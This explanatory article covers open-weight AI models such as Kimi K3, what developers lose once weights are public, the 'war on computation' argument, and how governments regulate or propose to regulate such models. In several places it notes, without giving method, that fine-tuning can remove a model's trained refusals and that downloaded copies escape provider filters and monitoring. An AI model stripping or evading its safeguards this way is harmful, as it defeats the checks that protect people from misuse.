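# Open AI model weights and the "war on computation" argument about government control

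## What is an open-weight model, and what changes once its weights are public?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Developers in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, some of them only months behind the best commercial services, and governments have begun to ask whether to restrict this. Supporters of restriction point out that nobody can recall a published model, and they fear that some people will use one to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Opponents reply that a state could enforce such limits only by watching what people run on their own machines, and some of them call this kind of AI regulation a "war on computation". Both positions depend on what a file of weights is, what it takes to run one, and what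 the developer can still do after release.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. Software converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed series of steps, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by.

Training sets the values of the weights. The developer's computers run the model on a huge body of text, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over weeks or months, and at great expense, the weights come to encode patterns in the text. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, these patterns range from statistical links between words to facts and rules of thumb for reasoning.

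Running the finished model doesn't change its weights. A computer loads them into memory, applies them to a new input and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This takes far less compute, or processing power, than training, but the machine needs enough fast memory to hold the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of chosen examples. It can teach a model a law firm's vocabulary or train it to stop refusing certain requests. According to AI Central, a user can adapt a general-purpose model in hours on a single high-end GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI) by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed.

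Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is very capable and very large. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened it to customers of its own service on 16 July 2026. On 27 July, as the newsletter Interconnected reported, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files, and a political dispute in Washington followed within days. Dell's *Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's description of the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them to produce any one token. Most of the model consists of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and K3 routes each token through 16 of them. The rest must still stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

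The size of the files is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with mostly 4-bit weights, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that the download was 1.56 terabytes.

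### From closed service to open source

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Users send it text and receive text back, on the provider's terms. Those terms can differ between users. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI launched over ten days in November 2026, all of them closed.

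For a model to count as open source, its developer must release more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also requires enough code and information about the training data for others to use, study, modify and share the system, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). The OLMo models from the research institute AI2 are among the few that come with their training data and training code. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many people nonetheless call all of these models "open source", though Willison observes that Moonshot's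 own materials describe K3 as "open weight".

Open-weight models fall in between, and their licences vary, sometimes within one company. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8 model under the permissive Apache licence but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

| Type of release | What the public receives | What a user can do | What the developer keeps |
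|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model (Claude Fable 5.2) | Access to a service | Send requests within the provider's rules | Control of price, customers, safeguards and retirement |
| Open weights with commercial conditions (Kimi K3) | Weights and supporting code | Run, modify and share; large resellers need an agreement | Legal claims under the software licence |
| Open weights with a permissive software licence (Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters) | Weights | Run, modify, share and sell | Very little |
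| Open-source model (OLMo) | Weights, training data and training code | All of the above, and also inspect and repeat the training | Very little |

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 grants anyone, free of charge, the right to use, copy, modify, publish and sell the model, but it sets two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to the model itself must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The licence contains no list of forbidden purposes, only a general duty to obey applicable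 law.

### What it takes to run one

The right to run K3 is free, but users must pay for the hardware. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of the model. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommend eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) adds that the model can "barely fit" in a single eight-GPU B300 server and needs at least sixteen of Nvidia's previous-generation B200 GPUs.

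An individual would therefore have to rent GPUs. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Buying answers from a company that already runs the model is much cheaper. On release day, Willison found seven such hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter, most charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

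A university with a good computing cluster could run K3 by itself. One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on two machines with eight H200 GPUs each. It started in 13 minutes and gave a single user 16.8 tokens a second, or about a dozen words. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, which is enough for a research group but far too little for a public service. A company with many customers would need more hardware. Mozilla's configuration for serving K3 lists 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The company would also need engineers to keep the chips working and, if it resold access, a contract with Moonshot.

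Alibaba's Qwen3 4B is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It has 4 billion parameters, one seven-hundredth as many as K3, and fills about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* gave it 43 points on a general capability index at the end of 2025, compared with 57 for an Alibaba model almost sixty times its size. Qwen3 4B can do simple jobs such as sorting documents, but it can't replace K3.

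### What the developer gives up

If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, every copy already downloaded would keep working, and the licence lets the owners of those copies pass them on. Weights do not expire and need no connection to their developer, so there is no way to turn them off remotely. A court could order known holders to destroy their copies, but nobody has a list of all the holders.

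The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A closed provider can log requests, look for signs of fraud or hacking, and suspend an account. When someone runs K3 on their own hardware, Moonshot receives no record of what they do with it. Moonshot also cannot refuse anyone access, as Anthropic can with Mythos 5.2. The licence gives Moonshot a claim against a large cloud company that breaks the terms, but it is of little use against an anonymous downloader.

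Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards most. Closed providers train their models to decline some requests and place filters around them that block or divert others. On a set of 80 programming tasks, some related to cybersecurity, Moonshot's own benchmark results show that OpenAI's cyber filter stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on 10, while Claude Fable 5 fell back to a substitute on 13 and refused one, according to Dell's copy of the model description. These filters run on the provider's servers, so a file of weights doesn't include them. It does include the refusals the developer trained into the model, but users can remove those by fine-tuning. A closed provider that finds a hole in its safeguards can fix the service for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

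Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is K3 with a great deal of further training. As a precaution, the company this time removed cybersecurity data from the training material before release. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released version solved 81% of the problems in one of Moonshot's internal tests of cyber skill, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and the original K3 remains in circulation.

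Some control remains after the weights are public. Moonshot can still monitor and refuse customers on its own service, as any closed provider can, and so can every other host. Only those who can run a model themselves escape this control completely. For K3, that means organisations with the necessary hardware, since few people own eight B300 chips, but nearly everyone can run Qwen3 4B.

### What the user gains

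Many organisations put privacy first. A hospital or bank that runs a model inside its own network sends no confidential text to an outside company. This requires owning or controlling the hardware, because a customer who pays a hosting company to run K3 shows that company the same text a closed provider would have seen.

An organisation with its own copy of a model can also keep it for as long as it likes, at a cost that no supplier can raise. By contrast, according to AI Central, when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service, every application that relied on them had to move to another model or stop working. An organisation can also modify its own copy as it pleases, although fine-tuning on a single GPU is realistic only for small and medium-sized models, not for K3.

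In exchange, the user takes on the closed provider's work of running and securing the machines, updating the software and complying with the law. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites this burden to explain why more large enterprises have adopted closed AI (73%) than open models (57%), according to Mozilla's figures. Open weights also don't reveal the training data, so a user cannot check what the developer trained the model on or whether copyright owners might object.

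### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the open model's score. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368.

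The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. This lets the index put models released years apart on one scale.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights were released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Across these four models, the lag at release did not shrink steadily.

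Three months is probably a low estimate, because Raschka counts only models on public sale, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, as would be expected if developers tune their models to questions they can see. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models in November 2026. The lag in cybersecurity is measured separately. K3.1 Pro's results also vary by test. In Moonshot's comparison, reprinted in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on a test of practical computer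 tasks, but lost by 39.4% to 65.8% on a set of hard academic questions.

All these figures describe models that few people can run. Tom's Hardware reports that in Mozilla's September data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's general index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

### Five places where a rule could act

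A government that wanted to limit open-weight models, or the harm people do with them, could intervene at training, publication, hosting, hardware or use.

Training a model of K3's size takes a great many chips, and the company doing it is easy to identify. A government can set conditions before the weights exist if the developer is within its reach. K3's developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing. Publication is a single act, which for K3 was an upload on 27 July. A rule on publication applies to one known developer and has to work before the first downloads, because after that it can affect only later releases.

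Hosts include websites such as Hugging Face that distribute the files and companies that run the model for paying customers. Rules for hosts would reach most of the people who use a model as large as K3, since so few have the machines to run it, but would miss anyone who already has a copy and the chips needed to run it. A government can also regulate who buys those chips, who rents them out and to whom. This would do something to limit the use of a model that needs eight of the most advanced GPUs on the market, but almost nothing to limit the use of a 2-gigabyte model that runs on a laptop.

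Rules on use apply to the person who commits fraud or breaks into a network, whichever model they used. These rules do not require control over weights or machines, but they depend on finding the culprit and often take effect only after someone has been harmed.

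## What does "war on computation" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

Opponents of laws that limit what people may run on their own computers call such laws a "war on computation." Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner, used the phrase in a December 2011 talk that started from copyright. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied it to AI regulation since 2023.

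### Doctorow's argument

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk given to a hackers' congress in Berlin, recounts failed attempts at copy protection and then describes how lawmakers judge any rule about a technology. They ask whether it will work and what else it will damage. No parliament would regulate wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. People may disagree about banning hands-free phones in cars, but a car without the phone is still a car. From cases like this, lawmakers learn that they can remove one feature from a complex machine and leave the rest intact.

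Doctorow argued that a computer is more like the wheel than like a machine with separate features, even though its spreadsheet and games seem to be separate. Its processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another, and every program is a sequence of them. A processor that can run a spreadsheet can also run a program that copies films. If a manufacturer removed the instructions that the copying program uses, the spreadsheet would stop working too.

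The manufacturer could instead add software that blocks forbidden programs. A list of banned files is easy to evade, since a small change to a program produces a new file. Recognising a program by its behaviour is harder, and the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no general method can do this from the code alone in every case. The blocking software must therefore monitor programs as they run, or refuse any that some authority hasn't approved. It must also stop the owner from removing it. Doctorow concluded that a locked-down "appliance" is "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

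One of Doctorow's examples was Sony, which had shipped 6 million music CDs with software that hid itself from the computer's owner and stopped other programs from reading the sound files. Another was Nintendo's 3DS console, which disabled itself if it detected altered system software. He also cited the Stop Online Piracy Act, then before the US Congress, which would have prohibited tools for getting around website blocks. According to Doctorow, the film industry's lobby had circulated a memo arguing that such blocking would work in America because it worked in Syria, China and Uzbekistan. Congress shelved the bill a few weeks after the talk.

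Doctorow also expected such rules to multiply because, he argued, lawmakers treat each failure as a reason for a further rule. He compared this to the nursery rhyme about the old lady who swallows a spider to catch a fly. A film company that encrypts its films has to stop customers from finding the key, then from sharing it, then from telling others how they found it. A 1996 treaty led governments to outlaw all three, but people kept copying.

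He said copyright was only "the 0.9 beta version of the long coming war on computation". More powerful groups would follow the entertainment industry, because software was coming to control radios, cars, 3D printers and laboratory equipment. He admitted that some of this software would frighten him too. But he predicted that "all attempts at controlling PCs will converge on rootkits", hidden programs that take control of a machine away from its owner, and that attempts to control the internet would end in surveillance and censorship.

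A shorter essay version, "Lockdown" (Doctorow, 2012), appeared on the website Boing Boing on 10 January 2012. That summer, a sequel, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (Doctorow, 2012), defined the war as what happens when "control freaks in government and industry" demand remote control of people's computers. Doctorow allowed for possible exceptions for aircraft and nuclear plants, which already face so much inspection that government control of their software might not spread to the rest of life. He did not extend this to self-driving cars, arguing that a rule allowing only approved software on the roads would invite the same rule for computers on the internet.

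His account of the hardware is sound, but his prediction has proved less accurate, at least in its bleakest form. As he noted in 2012, Apple's phones ran only software that Apple had approved, and such locks are now common. But companies imposed them, mostly for their own reasons, and buyers can still choose a computer that runs any software they like.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

Opponents of AI restrictions often cite an earlier attempt by the US government to limit encryption software. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it, and by the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could encrypt data well enough that the police couldn't read it.

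In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to scramble telephone calls while still letting investigators listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. An investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves and unscramble the calls. The scheme was voluntary. The administration hoped that its own purchases would make the chip a standard, but few others wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could have the chip's strong encryption without the stored keys being able to unlock it. The chip sent a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, but only a 16-bit checksum protected this block, so a computer could find a forgery that passed after about 65,000 attempts. Within a few years the administration had given up on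 the chip.

The government also classed strong encryption as a munition and required permission to export it. Companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days. The government also could not recall software that was already public. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

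In January 2000 the government relaxed most of these restrictions. Companies could now export ordinary commercial encryption after a technical review, and programmers could publish encryption source code online if they notified officials. Software firms had complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, and some courts had held that source code was protected speech.

Doctorow retold this history in *The internet was made for privacy*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Pluralistic, writing that the NSA had "banned civilian access to a whole branch of mathematics". That overstates the ban, since Americans could legally use strong encryption within the United States throughout the dispute. PGP closely resembles open weights such as Kimi K3 in one way, since nobody could recall the file. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model that finds security flaws can help an attacker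 directly. When the export limits failed, the US government relaxed them rather than inspecting people's computers, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Doctorow's nursery rhyme.

Other governments have kept trying. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist had pointed his readers to Doctorow's essay in *Lockdown* (2012). In November 2026 he devoted a podcast episode to why the messaging service Signal might leave Canada over a bill's rules on encryption and metadata retention.

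### How the phrase reached AI

Thierer took up the theme in "Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control", posted on Medium on 29 May 2023 in response to a proposal from Microsoft. On 25 May, the company's president, Brad Smith, had called for a new US agency to regulate advanced AI (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft published a five-part blueprint the same day. It included "safety brakes" for AI that controls power grids and other critical infrastructure. It also included licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend (GeekWire, *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*). Microsoft also wanted licensing for the data centres that run these models.

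Thierer published more essays that summer, according to his own list of publications. On 8 July he asked whether telecommunications licensing was a good model for AI, and on 19 July, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA 2 model, he asked whether AI policy would become "a war on open source". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already written to Meta about the leak of an earlier LLaMA model. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Thierer called their letter a threat and said policymakers view open source nervously as "something that's harder to control".

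In September the two senators proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Microsoft backed the plan in testimony to the Senate on 12 September, published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. The next day Thierer published "Blumenthal-Hawley AI Regulatory Framework Escalates the War on Computation", the first title on his list to contain the phrase.

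Two days later, he explained what he meant on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2023). He feared "an all-out war on computation and open source innovation in particular". In his view, some commentators and policymakers were about to replace a hypothetical danger, very powerful AI, with a real one, "authoritarian govt control over computation/science". The claim about government control is political, and Doctorow's account of processors and programs is not enough to establish it.

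Thierer had given some of his reasons in a longer study that June. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that humanity may invent something so destructive that only far-reaching policing and surveillance could prevent catastrophe. In his summary for the Technology Liberation Front (2023), Thierer argued that a global AI regulator would be unwise and would probably fail, because many countries would refuse to take part. He cited the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that humanity would probably not survive the century without a single world government. Russell was wrong, and Thierer thinks a world government would have carried existential risks of its own.

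In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he accepted that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He used the phrase "war on computation" there to describe limits on computing power, and disputed that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. He compared these limits to the rules on nuclear power, which he believes governments have regulated out of existence.

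Others have since adopted similar language. After the US Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, a commentary in the Washington Examiner described a "War on Compute" that was just beginning. By July 2026, when Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers, the dispute had moved closer to Doctorow's original subject. Stout (2026) described it in *Open Models, Closed Minds* as a fight more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what AI can do.

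Doctorow and Thierer disagree on more than they agree on. Thierer sees AI as the most important general-purpose technology of modern times, and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) he urged Congress to prepare the country "to win the computational revolution". Doctorow is a critic of the AI industry. He describes his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to AI* as being about how to be an effective AI critic, and he uses "reverse centaur" to mean a worker who serves a machine instead of being served by it. In *Pluralistic* he insists that no computer can be "Turing-complete minus one", meaning able to run every program except the unwanted one. In the same piece, he also calls for governments to ban companies from collecting, mining and selling personal data, and blames governments for not having done so decades ago. A law that restrained AI companies but left people's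 own computers alone would fit his argument, though Thierer would probably see many such laws as part of the problem.

### The argument in five steps

Put together from the writings of Doctorow, Thierer and their allies, the argument against restricting open weights runs as follows.

1. A model that can do useful work can also do harm, and nobody can separate the two inside the model.
2. A government that wants to prevent the harm must therefore limit who may publish or possess the model.
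3. To enforce that limit, it must monitor computers and networks.
4. The companies that can still supply AI will be few, and the government can easily direct them.
5. The government therefore gains control over how people get and process information.

To support the claim that a model's helpful and harmful uses are inseparable, Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, a filing to a US government agency, quoted Jeremy Howard, the founding researcher of the non-profit group fast.ai. Howard's view was that with a general-purpose model "it's only possible to try to secure the use". For example, an explanation of how a security flaw works is the same text whether the reader means to repair the flaw or exploit it. The analogy with computers is weakened, however, because a developer can keep a model from learning a skill by leaving the relevant material out of its training, whereas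 every computer can run the forbidden program. Helpful and harmful uses can thus be separated to some degree, though when Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, the model lost only a small part of its cyber skill.

Whether a government goes on to limit publication or possession depends on what it is trying to achieve. In June 2023 the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo warned in *Open-Source LLMs* that open models had put the technology beyond the reach of rules for large companies, and that controlling it would take "an entirely different approach". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Thierer's own institute, R Street, then asked in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Both points count against relying on rules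 for closed providers, but a government can still punish harmful uses instead of restricting weights. Thierer recommends this, though he admits that constraining how people use released models will be difficult. A government has to act on the models themselves only if it insists on preventing harm before it happens.

In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer described the surveillance needed to stop developers from training advanced models without permission as "Orwellian". This objection is least convincing against a rule on publication, since officials can learn that Moonshot has uploaded K3 without searching anyone's laptop. It is more convincing against a rule on possession, because officials don't know who holds copies. Some campaigners also want the kind of controls that Doctorow described. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre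 proposes hardware that would allow only a certain amount of AI computation before the user needed new permission. Whoever granted the permission could turn the model off by withholding it. The proposal aims to prevent superintelligence and is far more drastic than a rule on publishing weights.

There is good evidence that governments can direct AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to government-vetted partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that by 9 July Fable 5 was back on sale and GPT-5.6 was reaching the public. Brad Smith thought the government had been right to act on the warning about Fable, but objected that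 it had "only one regulatory tool: an export control". Such an order could not have withdrawn the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

It is less certain that restrictions would leave only a few suppliers. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023 but seems to have moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it hosted an industry letter that credits open-weight AI with strengthening competition and spreading its benefits (Microsoft, 2026). But if other countries keep publishing models, Americans can keep downloading them, and the US government will not control the supply. Thierer himself told the US agency in 2024 that no American rule would limit what foreign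 developers do. Opponents who call restrictions both useless and tyrannical must therefore also argue that a government whose first rule failed would go on to block foreign models. Doctorow's account of failed copyright laws suggests that this could happen, though the end of the encryption dispute suggests that it is not inevitable.

The last step, to control over information, has the least evidence behind it so far. Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* warns that political forces will easily capture an AI oligopoly, and that the oligopoly will capture them in return. Some proposals from American politicians have given critics reason to worry. A bill from Senator Hawley would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for possible nationalisation before selling them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Taxpayers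 Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* includes Thierer's statement that a 2026 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn also "flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". The orders of June 2026 determined which models people could use and when, but not what the models said about politics, history or anything else. A government would need a further power to control that.

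### Does the phrase exaggerate?

The main objection to "war on computation" is that most proposals concern a few very large projects. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, calculated that the compute used to train leading AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that advanced training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or use without attracting notice. Governments can therefore regulate it without touching ordinary computers. The same researchers add that being able to govern AI through compute does not mean governments should. Doctorow's exception for aircraft and nuclear plants supports the objection, since very large AI data centres could be another special case that the state inspects closely without applying the same rules to everyone.

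The European Union's AI Act shows how narrow such a rule can be at first. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. CNAS (2024) counted only three or four existing systems above that threshold in March 2024. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 3,200 chips running for 90 days.

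Critics reply that a fixed threshold catches more people as computing gets cheaper. In February 2024 the software engineer Alec Muffett predicted laws on how much computing power anyone may have at home. A month later, he presented the case for compute governance in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* as a step towards such laws. The arithmetic partly supports the critics. If chips doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times faster after a decade, and about 100 of them could reach the European threshold in 90 days. By then the rule would apply to many universities and medium-sized companies. A single chip would still need about 25 years, so someone training a model at home would be unlikely to reach the threshold.

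A government can also raise its threshold, and European law allows the Commission to do so. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so a regulator worried about those abilities will want a lower threshold. The technology alone doesn't determine whether thresholds will rise or fall.

The objection is much stronger for training than for open weights, because running a finished model takes far less hardware. K3 needs eight or sixteen of Nvidia's newer chips, and Qwen3 4B runs on a laptop. Licensing only the largest training runs would leave almost all computing alone, so "war" would be a poor word for it. But if a government made it illegal to keep a copy of Qwen3 4B, it would be deciding what people may run on ordinary machines, which is what Doctorow was talking about in 2011.

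## Which restrictions on open weights have governments adopted or proposed?

The binding rules that the United States, the European Union and China had adopted by early December 2026 cover what government agencies may buy, what developers must document and test, and who may use advanced chips. None of them bans people in general from publishing, downloading or keeping open weights. Some proposals go much further, including a 2025 American bill that included prison terms for importing AI made in China.

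| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Release in the EU without required documents and, for the largest models, risk controls | Developers | Lighter duties, except for models with "systemic risk" |
| US orders against DeepSeek | In force | Government purchase and use | Federal agencies and contractors | Covers one company's models, open or not |
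| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing; sets up voluntary early testing | Federal agencies | No special treatment |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Issued November 2026 | Hardware for training and running models | Chip suppliers and data centres | No direct limit |
| China's export controls | Draft, with interim registration in force | Transfer of listed technology abroad | Chinese exporters | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
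| US export rule of January 2025 | Withdrawn | Transfer of closed weights | Anyone holding such weights | Exempt |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Training and release of the largest models | Developers | Covered, with a narrower shutdown duty |
| Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025 | Not passed | Import, export and joint research | Everyone in the United States | Would cover Chinese models |
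| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Frontier development without safety plans and outside review | Developers | Duties depend on capability |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Not enacted | Use in government and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and operators | Would cover Chinese models |

### Early proposals and lapsed rules

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported on powerful AI models with widely available weights. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to limit access to weights only if the risks warranted it. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that this fitted an argument researchers at Stanford and Princeton had made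 the year before. They wanted officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters.

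The bill had no exemption for open weights, though in its final form the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The developer of a released model would have kept some responsibility for fine-tuned versions, even ones it had never seen, unless somebody spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size when a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

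In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department placed export controls on model weights for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally have refused permission to export them to most destinations. It also applied to foreign companies. According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained its own model on advanced chips covered by US export law would have needed an American licence to give that model to another Chinese company.

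Yet the rule exempted open-weight models, so the Chinese company could have avoided it by publishing the weights. Export controls work by keeping things out of foreign hands, which is hardly possible once a file is on a public website. The department could have tried to stop developers from publishing weights, but it chose not to.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. A November 2026 regulation formally ended the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

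Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. Wilful violations would have carried the criminal penalties of US export law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill would also have banned joint research with Chinese institutions, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

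Hawley's bill sets no minimum size, so it would apply to Qwen3 4B, which runs on a laptop, as well as to a model that needs a whole server. It does not mention downloads, so a court would have to decide whether copying a Chinese file from an American website such as Hugging Face counts as importing it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

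### The European AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules in force. Its AI Act applies to developers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to ComplexDiscovery.

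A developer must normally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source software licence is exempt from only the first two duties.

The exemption doesn't cover every open-weight model. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 exclude models whose licences require a separate agreement for particular commercial uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires one from large resellers, so the company probably can't claim the exemption. Alibaba can probably claim it for the version of Qwen 3.8 that it released under the Apache licence.

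The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the Commission has said it is reviewing, and the Commission can also designate other models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense once anyone may download the weights, though it still matters before release.

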